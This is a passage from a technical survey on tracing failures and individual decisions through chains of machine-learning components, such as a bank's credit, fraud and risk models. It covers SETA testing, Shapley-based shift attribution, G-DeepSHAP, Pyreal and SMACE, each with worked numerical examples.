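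Chowdhury and D'Souza tested SETA on the vision system of a railway maintenance vehicle. A detector finds objects near the track and sends certain kinds to one of five classifiers, such as the one that reads the limit on speed signs. The test photographs triggered only two of the classifiers. The table shows the published attribution scores for four of the ten disturbances and adds their sums.

| Disturbance | Detector | Speed-sign classifier | Main-signal classifier | Sum |
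|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.013 | 0.10 |
| Snow | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Fog | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Brightness | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 1.05 |

Each number in the table is most likely the share of all a component's outputs that changed too much, since Chowdhury and D'Souza also describe the table as showing each model's erroneous predictions. The numbers can't be the *αᵢ* of the definition, which would add up to 1 for each disturbance. Nor can they be the unscaled *FCᵢ*, which must add up to 1 or more because every failing run contains at least one component that broke a relation. If so, the table shows that the detector was less stable than either classifier under all ten disturbances, but not how much of the blame for the failures belongs to each component.

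The definition of failure is a bigger problem, because it doesn't take the final output into account. Suppose adding a country code raises an applicant's fraud score from 22 to 35, and the bank refuses only applicants who score above 70. The decision stays the same, but SETA would record a system failure and attribute it to the fraud score. SETA would also miss a component that is consistently wrong. A credit bureau whose scores are all 30 points too low could satisfy every relation, because its errors don't depend on the disturbance.

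The relations can shift blame to the wrong component. The railway detector passes if the objects it finds in the disturbed photograph are a subset of those it found in the original. It therefore passes even if it finds nothing in fog, because the empty set is a subset of every set. The speed-sign classifier then has no sign to classify and doesn't run. SETA's published algorithm adds to the failure count of any component that ran on only one of the two versions of the input. If the run counts as a failure for some other reason, the classifier gets part of the blame for a sign that the detector missed.

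Even when both components run, a change in the detector's output can cause a change in the classifier's. If fog makes the detector draw its box around a sign slightly too far left, the classifier receives a different piece of the picture and may misread it, in which case both components break a relation. To check whether the shifted box caused the misreading, an engineer could re-run the classifier with the original box, much as Nushi and colleagues did. Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that SETA's attributions are correlational and suggest such interventions as future work.

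They also tried the program on three independent image classifiers, where they could check the results against known labels. It overestimated the models' accuracy by 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points. It ranked a small custom network as the least accurate, but VGG16, an established design, was worse by 0.16 points. That difference hardly matters in practice, and the estimates were close for a method that uses no labels. SETA's main advantage is that it can run automatically before every release. It is better suited to finding fragile components than to explaining a failure that has already happened.

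### Attributing a drop in performance to what changed

Sometimes performance drops even though every component works exactly as it did before, because the applicants or the economy have changed. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, developed a method at Amazon that covers such outside causes. It starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Every variable in the graph has a mechanism, which is its distribution given its direct causes. Multiplying the mechanisms together gives the distribution of the whole data set:

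$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n)=\prod_{j=1}^{n}P(X_j\mid \text{direct causes of }X_j)$$

If the data differ between two periods, at least one mechanism must have changed. The method replaces the old mechanisms with the new ones one at a time and measures how much each replacement changes the quantity of interest, such as an average. The effect of a replacement depends on which mechanisms have already been replaced, so Budhathoki and colleagues average over all possible orders, which gives the Shapley value.

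The method can also compare two groups. Budhathoki and colleagues applied it to the income gap between men and women in US census data from 1994, using only education and occupation as causes. Nearly all the gap came from the mechanism for occupation, meaning that men and women with the same education held different jobs.

In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) apply the same idea to a model's performance. They measure it by the average loss, a penalty for wrong predictions.

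Suppose the loss of the bank's risk model is the share of applicants it gets wrong. An advertising campaign raises the share of students among applicants from 10% to 40%, and a recession makes all applicants harder to predict, especially students.

| | Loss for students | Loss for others | Average with 10% students | Average with 40% students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the recession | 0.220 | 0.087 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
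| During the recession | 0.460 | 0.127 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

The loss has risen from 0.10 to 0.26. The campaign changed the inputs, and the recession changed the relation between inputs and outcomes. Either change can come first in the calculation.

| Order of replacement | Changed inputs add | Changed relation adds |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, then relation | 0.14 − 0.10 = 0.04 | 0.26 − 0.14 = 0.12 |
| Relation, then inputs | 0.26 − 0.16 = 0.10 | 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06 |
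| Average | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The Shapley shares are therefore 0.07 for the campaign and 0.09 for the recession, and they add up to the whole increase of 0.16.

The bank observes only the 0.10 and the 0.26, because the campaign and the recession happened together. Zhang and colleagues estimate the missing values by importance weighting. To get the 0.14, the bank takes last year's labelled cases and gives each student a weight of four and everyone else a weight of two thirds. To get the 0.16, it keeps last year's mix of applicants but gives more weight to outcomes that have become more common among similar people. Real applicants differ in many ways, so the method trains classifiers to tell old cases from new ones and calculates the weights from the classifiers' predicted probabilities. Weighting doesn't work if last year's data contain no students.

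Zhang and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained it on hospitals in the US Midwest, removed many older patients from the training data to create a known difference, and applied the model to hospitals in the South. The model's Brier score, which averages the squared errors of its predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. When the researchers added older Midwestern patients and retrained the model, the deterioration shrank by 36.6%.

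The method correctly identified age, but the 29.5% is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues used only 250 Southern patients. In a simulation where the true contribution of one change was 0.169, their estimates were typically off by about 0.18 with 1,000 samples and by 0.04 with 50,000. The bank would need many labelled cases from both periods, and the recession might end before it had collected them.

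### When the causal graph is wrong

How blame is divided depends on which way the arrows in the causal graph point. Suppose a model predicts a disease from a cough, and 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people cough. An epidemic raises the share of sick people from 10% to 30%, and nothing else changes. The share of people who cough then rises from 17% to 31%, and the share of coughing people who are sick rises from 47% to 77%.

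The correct arrow runs from the disease to the cough, and only the mechanism for the disease has changed. If an engineer draws the arrow the other way, both how often people cough and how often a cough means disease appear to have changed, and the method divides the blame between these two mechanisms. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation in which they changed a single mechanism. With the correct graph, the method assigned no blame to the other mechanism, but with the arrow reversed it assigned some to both. An engineer generally can't tell from data alone which way the arrow runs.

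Leaving all the arrows out of the graph can hide the cause. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits whose colour usually indicated the right answer, then changed how often colour and answer matched, and the model's accuracy fell. With the correct graph, the method attributed the whole drop to the link between answer and colour. When restricted to each variable's own distribution, it attributed none of the drop to colour, because the overall mix of colours had stayed the same.

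In *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026) report similar problems with the 2021 method, which two of them helped develop. They simulated an online shop whose revenue depends on prices, page views and the share of visitors who buy. The method identified the wrong causes when arrows in the causal graph were reversed. It also failed when arrows were missing, and a standard software test for incorrect graphs did not reject that graph. Even with the correct graph, the method failed when each period had only 30 days of data.

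Unlike the shop, the bank built part of the graph itself, so it knows that the credit score feeds into the risk model and that the risk estimate feeds into the rules. Leest and colleagues mention earlier work outside machine learning that treats each computation in a program as a mechanism. The bank also doesn't need importance weights for its own components, because it can run last month's cleaning code with this month's risk model and measure the result directly.

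The method can't do this for causes outside the pipeline. If losing a job reduces an applicant's income and also leads to a default, but the bank doesn't record job losses, the graph is missing a common cause. The method assumes that every relevant variable is in the data.

Newer methods need less causal knowledge, though most of them also give less detailed answers:

- Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution*, require only an order in which causes come before their effects. They combine importance weighting with regression, which predicts the outcome from its causes. For each mechanism, the estimate is still right if either the weights or the regression is right.
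- *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) separates changed inputs from a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. It measures the change in the relation on the kinds of cases that occur in both periods, which avoids guessing about the rest.
- *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) works without a detailed causal graph and adds confidence intervals, so an engineer can see how uncertain each share is.
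- *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) tests whether any sizeable subgroup has suffered a large drop in performance. In the loan example, it might pick out the students, whose loss more than doubled.

A bank that learns only that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed doesn't know whether to suspect the economy or a fault in its income field. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* lists measurement errors, changes in people's behaviour and unrecorded causes as possible reasons for such a change.

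### Why there may be no single component at fault

Even if the bank estimated the two missing losses perfectly, it could still divide the blame in several ways.

| Way of dividing the blame | Changed inputs | Changed relation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of each change alone | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Inputs first, then relation | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Shapley value | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Improvement from undoing only this change | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

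The sums differ because the two changes make each other worse. Together they add 0.06 more than the sum of their separate effects, because the campaign brought in the people whom the recession made hardest to predict. That extra 0.06 can't be attributed to either change alone. *From Outcomes to Components* (2026) measures the same kind of interaction in repairs that language models propose for corrupted traffic data and databases. Each repair specifies which records to edit and what to change in them, and correcting one of these parts can increase the gain from correcting the other.

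Zhou and colleagues would choose the second row. They argue that when the graph fixes the order of causes, the Shapley value averages over orders that can't happen. This argument is weak for the loan example because, although an applicant's income comes before the default, a recession can start before an advertising campaign. Zhou and colleagues accept that when causes are independent, there are no true shares to compare a method with.

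The bank's choice of repair depends on the last row. Ending the campaign would reduce the loss by 0.10, although its Shapley share is only 0.07. The recession has the larger share by every measure, and the bank can't end it. The bank could retrain its model for the new conditions, but that would require time and new labels. Stopping the campaign is quicker, if the bank can do without the extra customers.

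Two components can also be fully responsible for the same failure. In an earlier example, the fraud vendor multiplied its scale by ten, and the collection team's script, which kept its cut-off of 70, flagged 93% of customers instead of 30%. Either converting the scores back to the old scale or raising the cut-off to 700 would fix this completely, but with both changes the script would flag nobody.

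Correcting one component and re-running the rest would therefore find both the score and the script at fault. *CausalFlow* (2026) accepts this kind of result for language-model agents, holding a step responsible whenever replacing it turns a failed run into a success. The Shapley value would credit each repair with only 16.5 percentage points, even though either one alone would correct the treatment of 63% of customers, because both together would correct only 33% and the credit is split equally.

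The vendor didn't know about the collection team when it changed the scale, though most people would still blame it for not telling everyone who used the scores. Its other customers may already have adapted to the new scale, and the bank can fix the problem in a minute by changing one number in its own script. The bank should also record why the number changed, because the script will stop flagging anyone if the vendor goes back to the old scale.

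## Explaining one decision through a series of models

A refused loan applicant wants to know which facts led to the refusal, and an explanation of the bank's own risk model may not reveal them. In the loan pipeline that Chen and colleagues simulated, explaining the bank's model alone showed mainly that the fraud score and the credit score mattered a great deal. Only an explanation of the whole pipeline showed that the fraud score depended heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest credit account, and the credit score on the time since the last late payment.

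To find such facts, the bank can either treat the whole pipeline as a single model and test it on altered applications, or explain each component separately and pass the results back through the pipeline.

### Testing the whole pipeline on altered applications

LIME and KernelSHAP are widely used and work on any model because they need only its outputs. LIME runs slightly altered copies of an application through the model and fits a simpler model, usually a linear one, to the results, as *midr* (2025) describes. The simpler model's weights serve as the explanation. KernelSHAP runs cases that mix the applicant's values with baseline values, then uses regression to estimate the Shapley values. Either method can explain a chain of any number of models in terms of the chain's raw inputs.

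These extra runs take time. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, used KernelSHAP to explain a single credit model's predictions for 9,000 people. With 100 baselines and 1,024 groups of inputs, each person required 102,400 spliced cases. The whole job took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per person. In the loan trace, the credit bureau took 1.2 seconds to return a score. If each of 102,400 spliced cases needed a new score and the calls ran one after another, explaining one refusal would take 34 hours.

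The bank would also need access to the other companies' models. The bureau's service takes a name and a date of birth and looks up the borrowing record itself, so the bank can't ask what the score would be with one fewer missed payment. Chen and colleagues consider such access impractical because the models are proprietary.

Hwang and colleagues also measured how much such estimates vary between runs by explaining the same predictions five times, each time with a different sample of 100 baselines. For one neural network trained on a large credit data set, the most important input differed in 43% of the pairs of runs. In another example, two explanations of the same refusal shared none of their top three inputs. One listed the loan amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, and the other listed savings, the current account and credit history.

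The instability varies between data sets. On two smaller ones, the most important input stayed the same in 96–97% of runs. Hwang and colleagues also replaced the random baselines with a few typical ones. The reruns then agreed much more closely, but the top three inputs often differed from those calculated with the full training data, because the method was now comparing the applicant with different people. Hwang and colleagues recommend running an explanation several times and reporting how much it varies. A bank that gives an applicant three reasons should at least check that repeated runs produce the same three.

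### Passing the shares back

Chen and colleagues developed G-DeepSHAP, which explains one component at a time. It extends DeepLIFT, a 2017 method for passing credit backwards through the layers of a neural network. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019), an early workshop version, showed that DeepLIFT's "rescale rule" calculates an exact Shapley value for one part of a layer and then divides it among the inputs in proportion. G-DeepSHAP's generalised rescale rule does the same for chains that mix neural networks, decision trees and linear models.

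The calculation starts at the end of the chain. The bank first divides the difference between the applicant's output and the baseline's output among the inputs of its own model. Let Ψⱼ be the share that goes to score *j*, and let Δⱼ be the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's. Dividing Ψⱼ by Δⱼ gives a rate, the amount of final output that each point of the score accounts for. The company that produces the score then works out how many of those points each of its own inputs contributed. If input *i* contributed *φᵢⱼ* points, its share of the final output is

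$$\psi_i=\sum_j \phi_{ij}\,\frac{\Psi_j}{\Delta_j}$$

The sum covers every score that uses the input. If the chain has an earlier component, the same step repeats with these shares in place of Ψⱼ.

For example, suppose a credit score is *c* = 2*a* + *b*, where *a* is the number of missed payments and *b* is the number of cards at their limit. A higher *c* means more risk, the reverse of an ordinary credit score. The bank's output is max(0, *c* − 3) + *d*, where *d* is the number of other recent loan applications, so the first three points of the score have no effect. The applicant has *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *d* = 1, and all three are 0 in the baseline.

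1. The applicant's score is 5 and the bank's output is 2 + 1 = 3. The baseline's score and output are both 0, so the explanation has to account for 3.
2. In the bank's own model, *c* earns 2 and *d* earns 1.
3. The score's 5 points earned 2, so the rate is 2/5, or 0.4 per point.
4. The missed payments contributed 4 of the 5 points and the card contributed 1. Their shares are therefore 1.6 and 0.4.

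The exact Shapley values are slightly different. With only the missed payments, the score is 4 and adds 1 to the output. With only the card, the score is 1 and adds nothing. With both, the score is 5 and adds 2. The two-player game that introduced the Shapley value has the same payoffs, so the exact shares are 1.5 for the missed payments and 0.5 for the card. The rule gives the card too little because it values every point equally, although the first three points add nothing and the last two add 1 each.

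The shares still add up to 3, and Chen and colleagues prove that the total is right for a chain of any length. The proof requires an explanation of each component that satisfies efficiency, so that the points credited to a score's inputs add up to the whole difference in the score. Then

$$\sum_i\psi_i=\sum_j\frac{\Psi_j}{\Delta_j}\sum_i\phi_{ij}=\sum_j\frac{\Psi_j}{\Delta_j}\,\Delta_j=\sum_j\Psi_j$$

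Each step back therefore leaves the total unchanged. The total at the last component equals the difference in the final output, so the total at the raw inputs does too. Inputs that go straight to the bank, such as *d*, keep their shares. When Δⱼ is zero, the rule sets the rate to zero, which doesn't change the total because a score that equals its baseline value has no share to pass back.

A bank with many baselines repeats the whole calculation for each one and averages the results. A component with several outputs needs a separate explanation for each. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) proves that this is the only approach consistent with the usual conditions on Shapley values, though separate explanations can't show how the outputs relate to one another.

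### Where the rule goes wrong

Chen and colleagues show that the rule gives exact Shapley values when every component is linear. The exception is when a score equals its baseline value. Suppose a long credit history adds 20 points to a baseline credit score and a missed payment subtracts 20. The two inputs should get equal and opposite shares, but the rule sets the rate to zero, so both get zero.

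A score very close to its baseline value can cause a worse error if the bank's model changes in steps, as decision trees do. Suppose the baseline score is 635 and the estimated risk jumps by 6 percentage points when the score falls below that. The applicant's long history adds 20 points and a missed payment removes 21, which leaves 634. The rule attributes 6 percentage points of risk to each point of score, so it gives the missed payment a share of +126 percentage points and the history a share of −120. These add up to the correct total of 6, but the exact Shapley values are 6 and 0, because the missed payment would have caused the jump with or without the long history. Averaging this result with 99 baselines that cause no such problem would shrink the distortion to about 1.2 points in each direction, which could still change the order of the reasons.

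Another DeepLIFT rule, RevealCancel, handles this example correctly. It separates the inputs that push the score up from those that push it down and calculates exact Shapley values for the two groups. Here each group contains a single input, so the result is exact. But the bank would also have to run its model on scores of 655 and 614, which only the bureau could supply. Chen and colleagues note that the inputs can be divided into more groups, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of groups.

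They also acknowledge that the method doesn't guarantee implementation invariance, the property that two systems with identical outputs get identical explanations. If the bank in the worked case merged the credit score and its own model into one formula, it could calculate shares of 1.5 and 0.5 directly. If it keeps the two separate, the rule gives 1.6 and 0.4, even though every applicant gets the same result.

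For these reasons, Chen and colleagues think the method is better suited to debugging models and finding scientific leads. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest either running methods with stronger guarantees until the estimates converge or using models simple enough to understand directly. But one of their main examples, a loan refusal, is a high-stakes decision. They reply that neither alternative is feasible when several companies own the models. That is a good reason to prefer the rule to no explanation, but it doesn't make the shares the rule gives for an individual applicant more accurate.

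### Tests on loans and images

The simulated loan pipeline used anonymised applications for home-equity credit, which lets homeowners borrow against the value of their homes. Chen and colleagues first removed a ready-made risk score from the data because it was opaque. They then trained a tree model on 3 inputs to act as the fraud score and a neural network on 9 inputs to act as the credit score. A second tree model combined both scores with the remaining 10 inputs to predict who would repay. All three models learned to predict repayment, so the "fraud score" didn't measure fraud.

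They compared explanations with an ablation test, which replaces the inputs an explanation ranks highest with average values and measures how much the output changes. If those inputs raised the output most, replacing them should lower it sharply. They explained the outputs for 1,000 applicants, using 100 baselines for each, and replaced up to five inputs.

By this test, the rule did about as well as the best methods that treat the pipeline as one model, KernelSHAP and an older sampling method called IME, and was several orders of magnitude faster. Compared with LIME, it was about ten times faster and much more accurate.

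This is good evidence that the rule ranks inputs sensibly on average, but weaker evidence about any one applicant, because large errors for a few people would barely affect an average over 1,000. The final model was also not very accurate. Given one applicant who repaid and one who didn't, it would rank them correctly about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models shared no raw inputs, whereas a real bank and its fraud vendor may both use the applicant's address.

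In the image test, which had more inputs, a neural network reduced a picture of a handwritten digit to 100 numbers, and a tree model used these to decide, with 99.8% accuracy, whether the digit was a zero. The rule passed the shares back through the 100 numbers to the individual pixels. It was about ten times faster than the other methods, which used 100,000 samples each. When Chen and colleagues replaced the top 10% of pixels, the rule did better than KernelSHAP and LIME and about as well as IME. They suspect that KernelSHAP's default software settings may have distorted some of its explanations, so the comparison may be unfair to it.

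An engineer can also use the shares from the middle of a chain. In another experiment, a tree model combined five neural networks' predictions of whether a person would die. High predictions from one of the two most accurate networks lowered the final prediction. An explanation based on raw inputs such as age and weight would have hidden this odd relationship.

### Explaining the error instead of the prediction

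The last step in a chain can be a formula instead of a model. Chen and colleagues added a formula for the model's loss and used the rule to find which inputs had contributed to it. They trained a tree model to predict deaths from US health surveys from 1999–2008 and tested it on those from 2009–2014. In the data for the last four years, they deliberately changed body weight from kilograms to pounds, so a weight of 70 became 154.

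The fault barely affected the model's overall performance. The chance that the model ranked a person who died above one who survived fell from 86.8% to 86.0%. An ordinary explanation of the predictions didn't reveal much either, because the shares for weight followed the same general pattern as in the training data.

Explaining the loss revealed the fault. The model had learned that heavier people were less likely to die, so the inflated weights made it overestimate people's chances of survival. As a result, weight accounted for an unusually large part of the loss for people who died. The fault was hard to see among people who survived because it made correct predictions more confident.

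A simple check on the average weight would have found this fault sooner, without waiting for mortality data. Explaining the loss is more useful for finding changes that nobody thought to check for. In the unaltered data, for example, Chen and colleagues found that blood lead levels contributed much more to the loss in the later surveys than in the training data. The calculation was about a hundred times faster than methods that treat the model and the loss formula as one unit, so it is practical to run on many cases.

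### Exchanging shares between companies

Because the rule explains each component separately, Chen and colleagues propose that companies could explain a joint decision without giving each other their models. For the credit score, the exchange would work like this:

1. The bank explains its own model against each baseline person and sends the credit score's shares to the bureau.
2. For each baseline person, the bureau divides the share by the difference between the applicant's score and that person's score.
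3. The bureau multiplies this rate by the points that each of its own inputs contributed, and averages the results over all the baseline people.
4. The bureau returns one share for each input, and the bank adds these to its explanation.

The bank does the same with the fraud vendor. With 100 baselines, it sends each company 100 numbers, and a bureau with nine inputs, as in the experiment, would return nine numbers.

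The companies have to agree to cooperate and use consistent baselines. A mismatch could easily go unnoticed. In the worked case, suppose the bureau mistakenly uses a baseline with one card at its limit. The applicant also has one such card, so the bureau finds no difference there and attributes the whole score difference to the missed payments, which get a share of 2 while the card gets 0. With the 1 from *d*, the shares still add up to 3, so checking the total wouldn't reveal the mistake.

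The bureau must also explain the version of the score that the bank used, with the borrowing record as it stood that day. All the companies need an attribution method that satisfies efficiency. If several of them use the same input, such as the address, they need a common name for it so that the bank can add the input's shares together.

The exchange keeps the models private, but it can still reveal a good deal about them. In the worked example, the bank would send the bureau a share of 2 for a baseline person with a score of 0 or 3, and a share of 1 for one with a score of 4. The bureau knows these scores, so it could work out that the bank ignores the first three points.

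Shares can also reveal personal data. Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, reconstructed private inputs from explanations produced on Google, Microsoft and IBM services. The attack needed only 100 queries to the service. An attacker who also had a similar data set could estimate the inputs with an average error of 10%. Without one, the attacker could recover at least 30% of the inputs, with an average error of 14%. A bank would be in a similar position if it receives shares from a bureau and can request scores for people whose records it already has. The companies should therefore protect the shares as carefully as the borrowing records.

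Chen and colleagues simulated all the companies using a single data set. Their experiment shows that the calculation works, but not that competing firms would agree to it.

### From encoded columns back to the application form

Even after the bank has traced a decision back to its own inputs, those inputs may not match anything on the application form. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes work with staff who decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. Most of their confusion about a risk model came from having to interpret inputs such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE", rather than from the model or the type of explanation.

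The cause is often a transformation that helps the model but not the reader. One-hot encoding, for example, turns a category such as "self-employed" into yes/no columns, one for each type of employment. *Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents software that reverses such steps in the explanation.

| Transformation | Effect on the data | Correction to the shares |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot encoding | A category becomes several yes/no columns | Add the columns' shares together |
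| Scaling | A number moves to a standard range | None |
| Feature selection | The model never receives some inputs | Give those inputs a share of zero |
| Binning | A number becomes a range, such as 2,500 to 3,500 | Give the range's share to the original number |

Suppose the baseline person is an employee and the applicant is self-employed. The "employee" column changes from 1 to 0, which accounts for 0.8 percentage points of risk, and the "self-employed" column changes from 0 to 1, which accounts for 0.5. The applicant only needs to see one line attributing the total, 1.3 points, to being self-employed.

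The generalised rescale rule gives the same sum, because each column has only one input, the category, which receives all of the column's credit. The rule can also help in some cases where Pyreal has to stop. Zytek and colleagues note that it may be impossible to reverse a step that combines several inputs. But if the bank knows the separate debts behind a total, the rule can divide the total's credit among them. If the applicant owes 10,000 more than the baseline person and 8,000 of that is card debt, card debt gets 80% of the total's credit.

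Embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network produces from a text or a picture, are harder to explain. If the bank turns an applicant's description of the loan's purpose into 300 numbers, nobody can translate a value of 0.13 in position 57 back into words. The bank can still add the 300 shares together to get a share for the whole description, or pass them back through the network to individual words, as Chen and colleagues did with pixels. However, the shares for the bank's model come from embeddings that take some positions from the applicant and the rest from the baseline, and such a mixture may not correspond to any possible description.

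Codes for missing or special values can make a feature's effect appear reversed in an explanation. In the home-equity experiment, Chen and colleagues found that a low number of months since the last late payment counted in an applicant's favour, although a lender would expect the opposite. This is probably because the data set uses the code −7 for people with no late payments, which a model treats as a very small number of months. A useful explanation would replace the code with "no late payments on record".

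Filling in missing values causes a similar problem. If the bank told the applicant in the loan trace that "four years at your address" counted against them, it would be citing a value it had made up. Such values confused people who monitored satellites with a tool built by Zytek and colleagues, and they asked for the values to be marked.

Reversing the transformations seems to help the people it is meant for. In the Pyreal study, people with little experience of data or property rated the usefulness of explanations of house prices and school results from 1 to 5. One participant asked about the model's own inputs, "what does -0.58 bedrooms mean?" Explanations with those inputs averaged 2.4, and explanations with readable inputs averaged 3.1.

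People with more data experience preferred the model's own inputs, by 3.0 to 2.7. But when another group saw both versions side by side, even its more experienced members chose the readable one in 61 of 80 comparisons. These results measure how useful people found the explanations, not whether they understood the model correctly. Zytek and colleagues leave for future work a formal check that the converted explanations are still faithful to the model.

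### Related work in finance and medicine

Passing contributions back through a chain has since spread to investment. *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (Liang, Zohren and Cucuringu, 2026) studies models that set how much of each stock to hold. These holdings determine the returns, and changing them incurs trading costs. The method follows each trading signal's contribution through these steps to the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk.

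Some signals improved the ratio before costs but worsened it after costs, because they caused so much trading. An explanation of the holdings alone would not have shown this, much as an explanation of the bank's risk model leaves out the borrowing record.

Liang and colleagues estimate contributions from the local slope, the effect of a very small change in an input. This is fast, but it can mislead when the slope varies. In the loan example, one more point of credit score would add 1 to the output, while the applicant's existing five points added only 2 in total. On the investment models, the estimates correlated fairly well with Shapley values (0.76 for a tree model and 0.90 for a neural network).

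They then used only past data to reduce the influence of signals with persistently negative contributions and increase the influence of the others. For the neural network, the Sharpe ratio after costs rose from 0.58 to 0.83 over 2006–2024, and daily trading fell by about half. This is a harder test than ablation because the explanations had to be useful on later data.

*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) extends attribution to inputs connected in a graph by intervening on the links between them. This is related to explaining a pipeline's decision, since a pipeline is also a graph of components.

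In practice, developers may still explain each level separately. *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026) describes a system where five neural networks examine heart ultrasound videos for a valve defect, and other models then combine their outputs. Heat maps show which parts of a video influenced each network, and Shapley values show how much each network's output influenced the diagnosis. A doctor can look at both, but neither shows how much one part of the video contributed to the final diagnosis.

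### Objections to Shapley explanations

Some objections apply even to exact Shapley values for a single model. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) says that these values are sensitive to correlated inputs and can conflict with intuitive ideas of cause. It adds that they depend heavily on the choice of value function, the rule for calculating an output when some inputs are missing.

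Splicing cases, as this section does, is one such rule, and it can produce impossible cases. In the heart ultrasound system, each network produces one probability for a normal valve and one for a defective valve, which would ordinarily add up to 100%. Suppose a patient has a 90% probability of a defect and the baseline has an 80% probability of a normal valve. If a spliced case combines these two figures, its probabilities add up to 170%, and the models that receive it were trained on nothing like it.

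The alternative is to fill in the missing inputs with values that fit the known ones, but this can give credit to inputs the model ignores. Suppose a risk model uses income and ignores tax paid, and each can be calculated exactly from the other. Knowing either one then reveals the model's output, so each gets half the credit. Splicing would give all of it to income. Chen and colleagues prefer splicing because it identifies the inputs a model uses, which an engineer needs to know when debugging. It is also much easier to calculate.

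The choice of baselines can hide information too. Chen and colleagues recommend grouping people by traits such as age and gender and comparing each person with others in the same group. This gives those traits smaller shares, which they consider an advantage because people can't change these traits to reduce their risk. In lending, this could conceal discrimination. If a bank compares women only with other women, gender gets a share of zero even if the model treats women worse.

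Applicants may also mistake a share for the effect of changing an input. In the worked case, the card at its limit has a share of 0.4 under the rescale rule and 0.5 under the exact calculation. If the applicant paid off the card, the credit score would fall from 5 to 4 and the bank's output from 3 to 2. This improvement of 1 in the bank's output is at least twice the card's share. Whether it would change the decision depends on the cut-off in the bank's rules.

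## Explaining decisions where rules act on model outputs

A bank's lending decision can depend on its rules as well as on a risk model's estimate. An estimated risk of 11% leads to refusal if the bank's limit is 10% and may lead to a loan if the limit is 12%. If the bank refuses the applicant for being under 21, the estimate makes no difference. Attributing the 11% to income, debts and missed payments leaves out both the limit and the age rule.

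Companies keep such rules outside the model so that they can change policy quickly and enforce strict limits. *AI Assisted Workflow Optimization and Automation* (2026) describes a stack with legal limits at the top, internal policy below them and the model's score at the bottom. A match on a legal rule overrides the model. When false alarms increase, staff adjust the cut-off for the score but not the legal rules. The audit system receives the ID of the rule that fired, the evidence and a version number. This record fully explains a refusal under the age rule, but if the bank refused because the risk exceeded 10%, the record doesn't show why the model's risk estimate was so high.

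### Four difficulties that rules add

Lopardo and colleagues list four difficulties in explaining decisions that combine rules and models:

- Rules create sharp borders. If the applicant is 35, few of the altered copies that LIME tests have an age below 21, so the explanation may give age no weight even though a rule depends on it.
- Rules exclude some cases altogether. A bank that never lends to people under 21 has no repayment records for them. LIME and SHAP, the family of methods that includes KernelSHAP, may still test the risk model on invented 18-year-olds.
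- Reasons from rules and models have different units. Being two years too young and having one percentage point too much risk don't fit on a common scale.
- Several models may use the same input, and it may push their outputs in conflicting directions.

The last difficulty is that one input can affect a decision through several models. In *Explainable AI for business decision-making*, Lopardo (2021) uses the example of a phone company with one model that predicts a customer's risk of leaving and another that predicts the customer's future value, both from the same subscription data. If the company makes a special offer only when both predictions are high, a long contract may count in favour of the offer by raising the predicted value and against it by lowering the predicted risk. *Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) notes that existing methods explain a single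 outcome and don't cover several models with overlapping inputs.

Upadhyay, Isahagian and colleagues (2021), in *Extending LIME for Business Process Automation*, measured the effect of sampling impossible cases. They simulated loan applications in which a high credit value almost always came with a low risk value. Their model was accurate on such cases and guessed at random on the rest. When LIME sampled only realistic combinations, the average error in its weights fell by about a fifth, from 0.95 to 0.76 for credit and from 0.99 to 0.78 for risk.

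The errors varied widely between the 100 trials, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Upadhyay and colleagues also deliberately chose an extreme case; a real model may behave sensibly on unrealistic applications.

### How SMACE combines rules and models

Lopardo and colleagues developed SMACE (Semi-Model-Agnostic Contextual Explainer) for these systems. It uses the rules directly, since the company wrote them, but needs only the outputs of the models. It explains why a case did or didn't meet a rule whose conditions must all hold:

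1. Scale every input and model output to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the training data.
2. Score each condition by the distance *d* between the value and its threshold. The score is 1 − *d* if the case meets the condition and *d* − 1 if it doesn't. A score near 1 means that the case barely passed, and a score near −1 means that it barely failed.
3. Explain each model separately, normally with KernelSHAP. Remove the signs of the attributions and rescale them so that they add up to 1.
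4. For each input, add the score of its own condition to its share of each model's score.

If *r* is a condition's score and *φ* a model's attribution, the total for input *j* is

$$e_j=r_j+\sum_m r_m\,\hat\phi_j^{(m)},\qquad \hat\phi_j^{(m)}=\frac{|\phi_j^{(m)}|}{\sum_i|\phi_i^{(m)}|}$$

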